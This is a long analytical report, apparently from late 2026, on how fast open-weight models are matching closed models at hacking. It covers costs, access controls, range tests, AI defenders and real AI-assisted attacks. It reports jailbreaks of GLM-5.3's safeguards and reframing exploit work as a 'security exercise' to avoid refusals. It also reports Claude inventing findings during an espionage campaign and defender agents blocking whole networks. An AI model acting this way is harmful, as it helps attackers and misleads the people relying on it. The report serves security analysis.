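| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 70 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 35 |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 18 |

The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, so the actual memory requirement is somewhat higher. Lower precision saves memory but can make a model less capable, so a heavily compressed copy might not match AISI's results. 问舟 concludes that consumer graphics cards are essentially ruled out.

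Governments, cloud companies, AI developers and some universities own enough hardware to run K3.1 Pro privately. Others can rent the hardware. Nathan Lambert estimates that a larger model would need about 100 processors, at $10,000 a day. At the same daily rate of $100 per processor, the 40 processors needed for an 8-bit copy of K3.1 Pro would cost about $4,000 a day. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that, but a successful ransomware gang could. Renting the hardware makes little sense for a single attack that would cost a few hundred dollars through an API, but one private copy can run many attacks at once.

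Almost anyone can use an open-weight model by paying a host per token, because the host supplies the hardware and spreads its cost over many customers. Several companies may offer the same weights under different rules, whereas customers of a closed model must accept the developer's rules wherever they buy access. An attacker therefore needs only one host that doesn't monitor use closely, though a host can still keep records and help the police. If the attacker rents processors and installs a private copy instead, the cloud company sees much less of the activity, although it still has a customer to identify.

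Hardware is a much weaker barrier for GLM-5.3, the open-weight model with the best published results at exploit development. Its 320 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would take up about 320 gigabytes, half the memory of a single server with eight 80-gigabyte processors. Smaller models with K3.1 Pro's skills would remove much of the protection that hardware still provides.

### How companies and governments restrict closed models

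Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* notes that Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to partners in critical industries and later expanded the group. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 more widely available but relied on monitoring and bans. Limiting access keeps out many attackers before they can send a request. Relying on monitoring gives far more legitimate users access, but the developer has to recognise misuse when it happens.

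Governments can also restrict a closed model after release. Martin reports that the US government used export controls for its June 2026 order blocking foreign access to Mythos. The order worked because one American company controlled access. It applied regardless of what people were using the models for, so foreign defenders lost access along with any foreign attackers.

Anthropic announced on 8 December that it would stop every customer from using Claude to research ways to break encryption. According to Martin, this followed reports that the US National Security Agency had pressed AI companies to curb such research. Moonshot could put the same rule in a licence but could not enforce it on private copies of K3.1 Pro.

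Moonshot argues that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Maier calls this argument serious, and the June order supports it, because foreign defenders with their own copy of an open-weight model would not have lost access to it. But finding more flaws protects people only if someone fixes them, and open-source maintainers are far behind on fixes. Moonshot's argument is therefore much stronger for organisations that can repair their own code than for volunteer projects that already receive more reports than they can handle.

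## Comparing test results with attacks in the world

Cheap access to a capable model helps criminals only if the model can beat the people and systems that protect real organisations. AISI's network tests give little evidence about this, because nobody was defending the networks.

### What a defended company has that a range lacks

Many companies have staff, or pay a security firm, to watch for intruders. When an alarm goes off, they may disconnect a machine, change passwords or block the attacker's connection, and the attacker may have to start again from outside. On AISI's ranges an alarm has no consequences, so a model can set one off without being interrupted.

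The missing penalty matters most in long attacks, where models succeed largely by retrying. A model that has an 80% chance of completing a step on each try, and up to three tries per step, will need about 40 tries to finish a 32-step attack. If each try has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then stops the attack, the model will get through all 40 unnoticed only about 13% of the time (0.95^40). If the chance is 1%, it will go unnoticed about 67% of the time. In practice, the chance of detection varies during an attack, since a company may watch some machines closely and others hardly at all.

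Someone also has to act on the alarm in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes, so a company that checks its alerts only in the morning could lose control of its network overnight.

A real network may have no way in. Of AISI's ranges, only Zero Energy was also built without a guaranteed way in, and a configuration mistake started the models inside it. However, a criminal who fails at one company can try others, and needs only some of them to be weak. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, NCSC thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic security standards. NCSC also warned against treating the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

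A range run ends when the model reaches its technical goal, but a criminal still has to make money. That means finding data worth paying for, negotiating with the victim and collecting the payment without getting caught. The cost of a successful run, $42 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's networks, excludes this work. If criminals are short of people for it, cheaper break-ins may increase intrusions much more than paying victims. Spies don't need a payment, but they often need to stay unnoticed for a long time, which the ranges don't test either.

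### Tests with AI defenders

Few published tests have included a defender that responds to the attacker. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), which describes tests of AI agents on a network with security software, calls the agents' performance against responsive defences a critical gap in current knowledge. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, tried to fill this gap by adding AI defenders to four simulated networks. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own machines.

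The attacker had an hour to collect flags on the two simpler networks. On the two more realistic networks, which a commercial supplier had built for government and military training, the researchers counted the machines the attacker took over. The table combines the two defender models' results on the simpler networks because they were almost identical.

| Network | Defender | What the attacker achieved |
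|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 flags |
| 6 machines | One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 flags |
| 6 machines | An agent on every machine, or one controlling them all | No flags |
| 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 flags |
| 30 machines | One agent on one machine | 18 to 21 of 30 flags |
| 30 machines | An agent on every machine, or one controlling them all | No flags |
| Company | None | 11 of 13 machines in 4.2 hours |
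| Company | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 machines in 12.2 hours |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines in 4.8 hours |
| Health provider and government agency | None | 16 machines in about 48 hours |
| Health provider and government agency | Opus 4.6 | No machines in 6.9 hours |
| Health provider and government agency | alias2-mini | No machines in 4.7 hours |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise this as defenders cutting the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%. That range excludes the results for single agents on one machine, which made little difference on the 30-machine network, and for alias2-mini, which failed to protect the company.

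The complete successes are also less impressive than they look. On the 30-machine network, the defenders kept the attacker out by making every server unreachable. The scoring did not penalize this, but a real company could not do it for long because its staff and customers would lose access too.

On the supplier's two networks, the undefended runs varied a lot. In the weaker of two undefended sessions on the company network, the attacker took over 6 machines, the same number as against the Opus defender, partly because workstations crashed. On the supplier's other network, the undefended attacker took over 3 machines in its first session of about four hours, and reached 16 only after several long sessions. With a defender, the attacker took over no machines in five to seven hours, so the improvement is smaller than a fall from 16 to zero suggests. When alias2-mini was the defender, the network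 was protected mostly by the strong passwords and login limits it already had, because the model had put its blocking rules on its own machine instead of the ones under attack.

The defenders also had advantages. They knew the layout of the network, had administrators' passwords and, on the supplier's networks, started half an hour before the attacker. A company knows its own network but rarely knows when an attack is about to start. Each defender faced the attacker only once on each of the supplier's networks. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company, or for the supplier, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

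The most convincing result is the Opus defender's performance on the network of the health provider and the government agency. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes, by which time the monitoring system had recorded 4,157 alerts, and shut the attacker out 16 minutes later. On the company network, the same model changed the staff passwords but left the factory passwords on the monitoring tools, which the attacker used to recover the new staff passwords. The defender still appears to have slowed the attacker considerably.

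An active defender can stop an AI attacker that would otherwise have continued, but these tests don't show how far to discount AISI's scores. Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones, and a defender that catches Opus 4.6 in half an hour might miss GPT-6.2 Astra altogether.

### The record of AI-assisted attacks

The first prominent case came before any of the models that caused alarm in 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state. The company detected the campaign in mid-September and said that a small number of the intrusions had succeeded.

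Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion. The percentage may make the model sound more independent than it was, because choosing a target can matter more than thousands of routine actions. The attackers also had to check Claude's results, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by reporting passwords that didn't work.

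Some security researchers doubted the account, partly because Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would have let others check it or look for the same attackers. Anthropic also corrected the attack's stated speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. These doubts are more about how much the model did than about whether the intrusions took place.

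No model could complete The Last Ones at that time, or for months afterwards. OALABS studied a hacker who used two models against at least 14 companies, and neither model could complete the range. A model can evidently be useful in real attacks long before it can complete a range alone, if a person chooses the targets and corrects its mistakes.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in summer 2026, mostly by basic means. These were testing accidents and shouldn't be counted as criminal attacks.

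By 22 September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but Martin reported that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November, still described no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

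The two NCSC statements can be reconciled. The review covers the year to 31 August, according to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), so its evidence would mostly predate a rise that began in September. The statements also concern different things. Patches fix newly discovered flaws, whereas NCSC said in late November that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new. Attacks on forgotten keys and badly protected systems could grow quickly regardless of the number of patches.

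NCSC attributed the rise largely to "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that connect a model to hacking tools and run it through an attack. They do the same job as the harness in an AISI test. Security professionals developed them to test clients' defences, but attackers combine them with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to AI services. NCSC found that they work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers without such tools, and cost little to run at scale. They are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least until someone designs one for stealth.

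ARTEX was the framework NCSC had seen most. Its developers released it as an open-source tool in July, and criminals were misusing it by August, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). Martin adds that it was reportedly used to carry out an October intrusion at the European Commission, and that the FBI had seen criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate had risen almost eightfold. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the total covers all unauthorised access, with or without AI.

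On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that "super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence, and that a presidential order requires the FBI to use the term. The FBI named no victims or culprits and gave no number of incidents. Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations.

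### Whether open-weight models are behind the rise

NCSC's statement is the best evidence that open-weight models played a part, but NCSC also mentions resold access as an alternative and doesn't say how common each is. The resold access may well be to closed models. If so, some of the rise comes from attackers evading the bans and identity checks on closed models, and would have happened without open weights.

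Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, especially if it ran on a private machine. Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in detail because the requests went through its service. The best-documented cases are therefore likely to involve closed models, even if attackers use open-weight models just as often.

The traces that the FBI published on 5 December also do not show which model an attacker used. Some attack traffic is labelled ARTEX, but this identifies only the framework, and the FBI points out that attackers can change such labels.

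Kimi K3.1 Pro can't have started the rise that NCSC dates from September, because Moonshot didn't publish the model's weights until early November. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 fit the timing better, since their weights came out in late July and around the end of August. But criminals also began misusing the ARTEX framework in August, so the dates alone can't show whether the framework or the models contributed more to the rise.

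ARTEX also shows how little control a developer has over software after publishing it. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup, citing The Hacker News, reports that a search of internet data up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control pages, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the pages belong to researchers and professional testers, so the total isn't a count of attackers.

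### Whether the attacks needed frontier skill

The attack descriptions suggest that most didn't need a model as good as Mythos Preview. NCSC said the frameworks' tools gave attackers nothing that typical attackers couldn't already get, and that good basic security would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The FBI described attacks that combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain control. Such attacks are much closer to crossing a weakly defended range than to writing a new browser exploit.

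An older open-weight model like Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, could probably have carried out many of the attacks that NCSC describes, given a good framework and a person in charge. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation that found Kimi K2.5 competitive with the closed models of the time on structured security tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. ThreatRoundup says people still pick the targets and supervise the runs.

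If this is right, the autumn rise is weak evidence about what will happen when open-weight models match the best closed ones. The rise may have come from criminals learning to use skills that models had already had for most of a year. The effects of better exploit development would be additional and would probably come later.

### Whether better detection explains the rise

Organisations may also have become better at noticing AI-assisted attacks. The frameworks are noisy, and the FBI published details for recognising ARTEX on 13 November, before NCSC's statement. A company that would have recorded an intrusion as an ordinary break-in in the spring might have recorded it as AI-assisted in the autumn. Publicity can also lead people to suspect an attack where there is none. According to Skinner, officials blamed technical faults for most of the outages that hit Microsoft services and several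 US agencies in November.

Relabelling can't explain the Japanese figures, because they count breaches whether or not AI was involved. If better detection alone explained the increase, Japanese organisations would have had to miss or not report about 87% of their breaches in the spring, then detect and report all of them in October. Some improvement is plausible, but hardly that much. However, one attack on a shared supplier can lead many companies to file reports, so the number of separate attacks may have risen less than eightfold.

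Japan's counts rose, but they aren't broken down by tool or model, so the cause of the increase is hard to establish. NCSC has direct knowledge of how attackers are working but published no counts. Together, the two sources make it likely that AI-assisted attacks increased in the autumn, but the share due to open-weight models is unknown.

### The case that AI favours attackers

David Chismon, NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin summarises the argument, which Chismon made in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. An attacker gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or doesn't, and automated systems do well with such signals. A defender often can't tell whether an action has made the company safer.

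Mistakes also have different consequences for attackers and defenders. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, while a defender works on live systems that the company depends on, and a bad patch or an overly strict rule can take them down. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each risky action and answer for it. Some directors would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence.

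The tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues support Chismon's point, although the researchers presented the results as good news for defenders. Their agents blocked every server on one network. On another network, alias2-mini locked itself out of its own machine after four hours. A human defender would probably have hesitated before doing either.

The backlog of unpatched open-source flaws also supports Chismon's view, since AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. The rise since September also fits the prediction that AI-enabled attacks would grow while automated defences lagged behind, although a few months is too short a period to establish that the imbalance will last.

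### The case that AI favours defenders

NCSC's annual review was more optimistic about the longer term. Martin quotes its judgement that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own their systems and can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. The review adds that this advantage depends on investment and careful adoption. The agency is putting £60 million into the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of AI agents that will at first focus on detecting and blocking attacks. Chismon's warning that autonomous defence isn't ready to rely on is more persuasive because it comes from within the agency building Cyber Shield.

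The best evidence that AI helps defenders comes from using it to find weaknesses before attackers do, which is less risky than letting it respond to a live attack. A British government project called DROMOS began as a four-week pilot and found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of its research platform for weaknesses. It found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

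People still did much of the work. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government account of similar trials, describes a team whose AI agents challenged each other's findings in six stages before a team member checked every line and dealt with the false alarms. A government team with a limited amount of code can do this, but it is much harder for a small company with no security staff.

Defenders can also use better models than most attackers. *International AI Safety Report*, a commentary by the security firm NCC Group, argues that attackers have to hide their activity, while defenders can openly use the most capable frontier models. Illicit resellers weaken this advantage, and the lag of about five to seven months limits how long it lasts. Many of the autumn's victims would have gained little from it anyway, because they could have fixed their already well-known weaknesses without a frontier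 model.

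## Scoring the forecast and extending it into 2027

By 9 December 2026, eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, one of the four versions of the forecast had come true and the other three were still unresolved.

| Version | What open-weight models must do | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Match the closed frontier of spring 2026 on simulated network attacks | 7 April 2027 | Came true in early November 2026 |
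| B | Match the closed frontier of spring 2026 at exploit development | 7 April 2027 | Close, but not shown |
| C | Match the closed frontier of December 2026 | 31 December 2027 | Open |
| D | Measurably increase attacks in the real world | Early November 2027 | Open, with suggestive evidence only |

### Version A: network attacks

Version A came true when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, about seven months after Mythos Preview was announced and five months before the deadline. Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones once in July, but its average progress was well short of Mythos Preview's.

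The evidence for K3.1 Pro is slightly indirect because AISI compared it with Mythos 5 rather than Mythos Preview, and used its newer networks instead of The Last Ones. The verdict assumes that Mythos 5 is at least as good as Mythos Preview. The benchmark results in Epoch AI's June review support that assumption. The samples are also small, but a modest error would not change the verdict, because K3.1 Pro could be a little worse than Mythos 5 and still match Mythos Preview.

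### Version B: exploit development

No public result shows an open-weight model reaching Mythos Preview's 18 full exploits on ExploitBench, and K3.1 Pro has no public ExploitBench score. The best published score for an open-weight model is GLM-5.3's 54.4%, which counts partial progress. In the same comparison, Mythos 5 scored 78.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5%, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

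*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 also successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It used flaws that Mozilla had fixed in Firefox's public code but not yet in the version people use. In each case, opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the visitor's computer. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

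In one respect this is a harder test than ExploitBench, because the model had to get past the protections of a complete browser. However, the six successes are not independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on a further, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. The $1,000 is also only a small part of what Ament and colleagues spent on Firefox. The total was over $100,000, including early experiments and building a realistic test environment. They spent about the same on Chrome and never succeeded. Without the same test of Mythos Preview, these results can't show whether GLM-5.3 is as good.

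Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks doesn't settle the question either, because two accounts of it imply different dates. Barry places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from the model's launch in August gives January or February, when Opus 4.6 came out. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare GLM-5.3 with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Counting back from their October newsletter gives March or April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

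B will probably come true before its deadline, and K3.1 Pro may already have satisfied it. K3.1 Pro did far better than K3 on Moonshot's own exploit test. Based on Moonshot's early figures, Ament and colleagues thought it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

### Versions C and D

C is open because no open-weight model is known to have solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, which both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have taken over. K3.1 Pro failed in all 12 attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, but it is not evidence that the model was close to succeeding.

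The twelve months for D began when A came true, so it is far too early to judge D. NCSC's "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks started in September, before anyone could download K3.1 Pro, and most of the attacks did not need a model that good.

Two tests of GLM-5.3 show how easily criminals could misuse it. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Ament and colleagues described their Firefox work to the model as a security exercise and met no refusals, even on Z.ai's own service. Neither result is evidence that attacks have increased.

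### The forecasters' record

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamos | Open-weight models catch up at finding flaws by about October 2026 | GLM-5.3 scored level with Mythos 5 on CyberGym in August | Probably right about the skill |
| Lambert | Open models follow closed ones after 6 to 18 months | A came true after 7 months, or 8 from Anthropic's first internal use | Right, with a wide window |
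| Mollick | Chinese models could reach Mythos level by about January 2027 | Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October | Right for network attacks, though only a "could" |
| IAPS | Rival states match Opus 4.6 by September and Mythos Preview by November 2026 | Chinese models did so by July and October | Right about Mythos Preview, too slow about Opus 4.6 |
| Anthropic | Many companies have Mythos-class models between December 2026 and June 2027 | A few had them by the autumn | Too slow about the first rivals, too vague about "many" |
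| NCSC | Open-weight models reach the December 2026 frontier during 2027 | Not yet due | Open |

Stamos's verdict depends on Z.ai's own scores on CyberGym, a test that uses known flaws. Stamos expected a wave of ransomware gangs weaponising new flaws, but it has not appeared.

Anthropic's forecast was too slow, partly because OpenAI had already come close before Anthropic made it. In early May, Axios reported that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights about three months after the forecast. OpenAI, Moonshot and Z.ai can now each reasonably claim to have a Mythos-class model in at least one kind of hacking, though readers may disagree about whether three companies count as "many".

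The Five Eyes' forecast of "months" and AISI's of "soon" are too vague to score, though neither looks wrong. The chief executive of Securin predicted that open-weight models would match the frontier within "a few weeks", which was much too early.

IAPS came closest to the right date for Mythos Preview by adding an estimated lag to the closed model's release date. Its accuracy was partly luck, but the same method can give a date for C.

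### When open-weight models might reach the December 2026 frontier

The projections below add three published lags to the release dates of the two models that have solved Zero Energy.

| Lag | GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 7 months (AISI, July 2026) | January to April 2027 | March to June 2027 |
| 6 to 7 months (Epoch AI, October 2026) | March to April 2027 | May to June 2027 |
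| 6 to 10 months (AISI, most of 2025) | March to July 2027 | May to September 2027 |

Every date falls within 2027, as NCSC forecast. C would fail only if open-weight models took more than 13 months to match GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly twice the longest lag in AISI's 2026 range. On these figures alone, NCSC's "likely" (roughly 55 to 75%) looks cautious.

But the projection assumes that the lag stays the same after a sudden jump in closed models' skill. AISI said in July that its estimate did not predict that the lag would hold. K3.1 Pro has since repeated the spring jump on simulated networks after about the usual lag. This is some support for the projection, but it is only one case.

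The jump to the Astra models may be harder to repeat because they did original security research on Zero Energy. C also covers exploit development, and GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score is little more than half of GPT-6 Astra's. An open-weight model could solve Zero Energy in the spring and still take months longer to meet C's exploit development requirement.

### Why the lag could grow

The leading open-weight models in these hacking tests all come from Chinese companies, which have less computing power to draw on than their American rivals. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. The capacity added each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year. If those shares and that growth rate continued, the time China would need to reach the current American level of additions would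 be

ln(72 / 10) / ln(2.5) ≈ 2.2 years

Chinese developers have so far lagged by more than two years in computing but only about half a year in their models' hacking ability. They have evidently compensated for having less computing, perhaps through more efficient training, learning from closed models, or renting computers abroad. Compensating may become harder if the next improvements depend mainly on scale.

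US export controls limit the chips China can buy. In June, Pukar Hamal, the chief executive of SecurityPal AI, said China lacked the "bleeding-edge chips" and the data to develop a competitive frontier model, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Moonshot launched Kimi K3 about three weeks later. K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking, so the chip shortage may have slowed Moonshot, but it did not stop the company from competing.

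Nathan Lambert argued in April that open models would soon fall further behind in overall capability. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that closed models handle a wide variety of situations reliably, while open ones are better at keeping up on well-known benchmarks. Lambert put the leading closed models at 3 to 5 trillion parameters and the largest open ones at about 1 trillion. Larger models also bring new technical problems in training. Clark similarly suggested in July that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes lack closed models' ability to generalise.

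Epoch AI's general capability index gives Lambert a little support. *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening. The gap since January averaged 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

An increase of one month is too small to establish a trend, because the lag for any one open-weight model depends heavily on which closed model it is compared with. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is eight months if K2.6 is matched with GPT-5 and five months if it is matched with Gemini 3 Pro.

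The argument that open-weight models will fall further behind is weaker for hacking than for AI in general. The hacking lag measured by AISI shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch AI's measure of the general lag grew slightly. Lambert had allowed for something like this, guessing that most hacking skill could come from very good coding, which developers can teach with public code. The difference in size between open-weight and closed models had also narrowed by July, when Moonshot's K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters.

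The Decoder suggested that filters on closed models could make hacking harder to learn from their output than other skills. Epoch AI's figures fit this explanation, since they show open-weight models lagging closed ones by 6 to 7 months in hacking and about 4 months overall. However, CAISI (2026) found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which was further behind overall than in hacking. The evidence is too mixed to show that the filters are slowing open-weight developers down.

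Developers could also keep their best weights private. Z.ai did so for two weeks with GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but Epoch AI's data list Qwen 3.6 Plus as API-only. Filtering training data seems less likely to lengthen the lag, since Moonshot removed security data from K3.1 Pro's training with little effect on its score.

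A two-week delay hardly affects a forecast that runs to the end of 2027, and if one developer stops publishing weights, another can take its place. But Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are all Chinese, so their government could stop all three from publishing with a single decision. That risk can't be estimated from past lags, and it is a good reason for NCSC to be less confident than the projection alone would justify.

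### Why the lag could shrink

Open-weight developers can improve a model's hacking skill quickly without building a new model. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by training GLM-5.2 further, and launched it two months after GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws but had not intended its ExploitBench score to more than double. Moonshot used a similar approach to improve K3 into K3.1 Pro in about three months.

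Z.ai also used AI agents to build many of the practice environments, because its staff could not build enough themselves. As agents improve, this work should become cheaper for every developer, including closed ones. Cheaper training therefore shortens the lag only if it helps developers with less money and computing power more than it helps others. Further training of this kind may also bring diminishing returns until the developer trains a larger base model.

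Distillation could help open models even if the filters on closed models work, because the filters still allow ordinary programming. If Lambert is right about coding, a model could learn much of what it needs from the permitted answers. Lambert thought distillation helped open models on benchmarks to some extent, but not necessarily by much.

Competitors may also gain easier access to the filtered skills. In June OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, more permissive, Axios reported. OpenAI requires organisations to register before using its most capable hacking models, which makes large-scale copying harder, but a wider group of users gives competitors more ways to obtain the models' output.

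The measured lag would shrink if closed developers waited longer to release finished models, even if open-weight developers continued at the same pace. An extra two-month delay would shorten the lag by two months, and defenders would lose that preparation time unless they had early access to the closed model. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release, but OpenAI shows no sign of slowing down. It launched GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra ten or eleven weeks apart.

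Cheaper training is the best supported of these, because two companies have already made large improvements that way. It could offset some of Chinese developers' disadvantage in computing power, and a lag of about five to eight months seems reasonable for 2027 as long as they keep publishing weights.

### How capability rises while the lag stays the same

With a constant lag, open-weight models improve as fast as closed ones, only later. If L is the lag, then

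open-weight capability at time t = closed capability at time t − L

If open-weight models lag closed ones by six months, the best open-weight model of December 2026 would be about as good as the best closed model of June 2026. By June 2027, open-weight models would match the closed models that solved Zero Energy. Closed models would presumably have improved further by then, but a company whose network resembles Zero Energy could still be hacked with an open-weight model.

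Open-weight models improved a lot during 2026. In June, the best open-weight model got only about a third of the way through The Last Ones on average. By November, anyone could download K3.1 Pro, which can sometimes complete attacks on better-protected networks.

Hardware still limits who can run these models privately. The full GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, has 320 billion. At 8 bits per parameter, the full model's weights take up about 753 gigabytes and need ten 80-gigabyte processors, while Flash needs four. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the general performance of frontier models within a year. If the same were true of hacking, a home computer could run a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview by about April 2027. That seems optimistic, since even at 4 bits per parameter the full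 GLM-5.3 needs more than ten times the memory of a 32-gigabyte card.

Defenders have to keep up with what the models can do, whatever the lag. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 at most 48 hours to exploit each Firefox version. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly, which may be too slow when a published fix can become a working attack in less than two days. The researchers recommend that software makers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them, and then move them from test versions to users faster.
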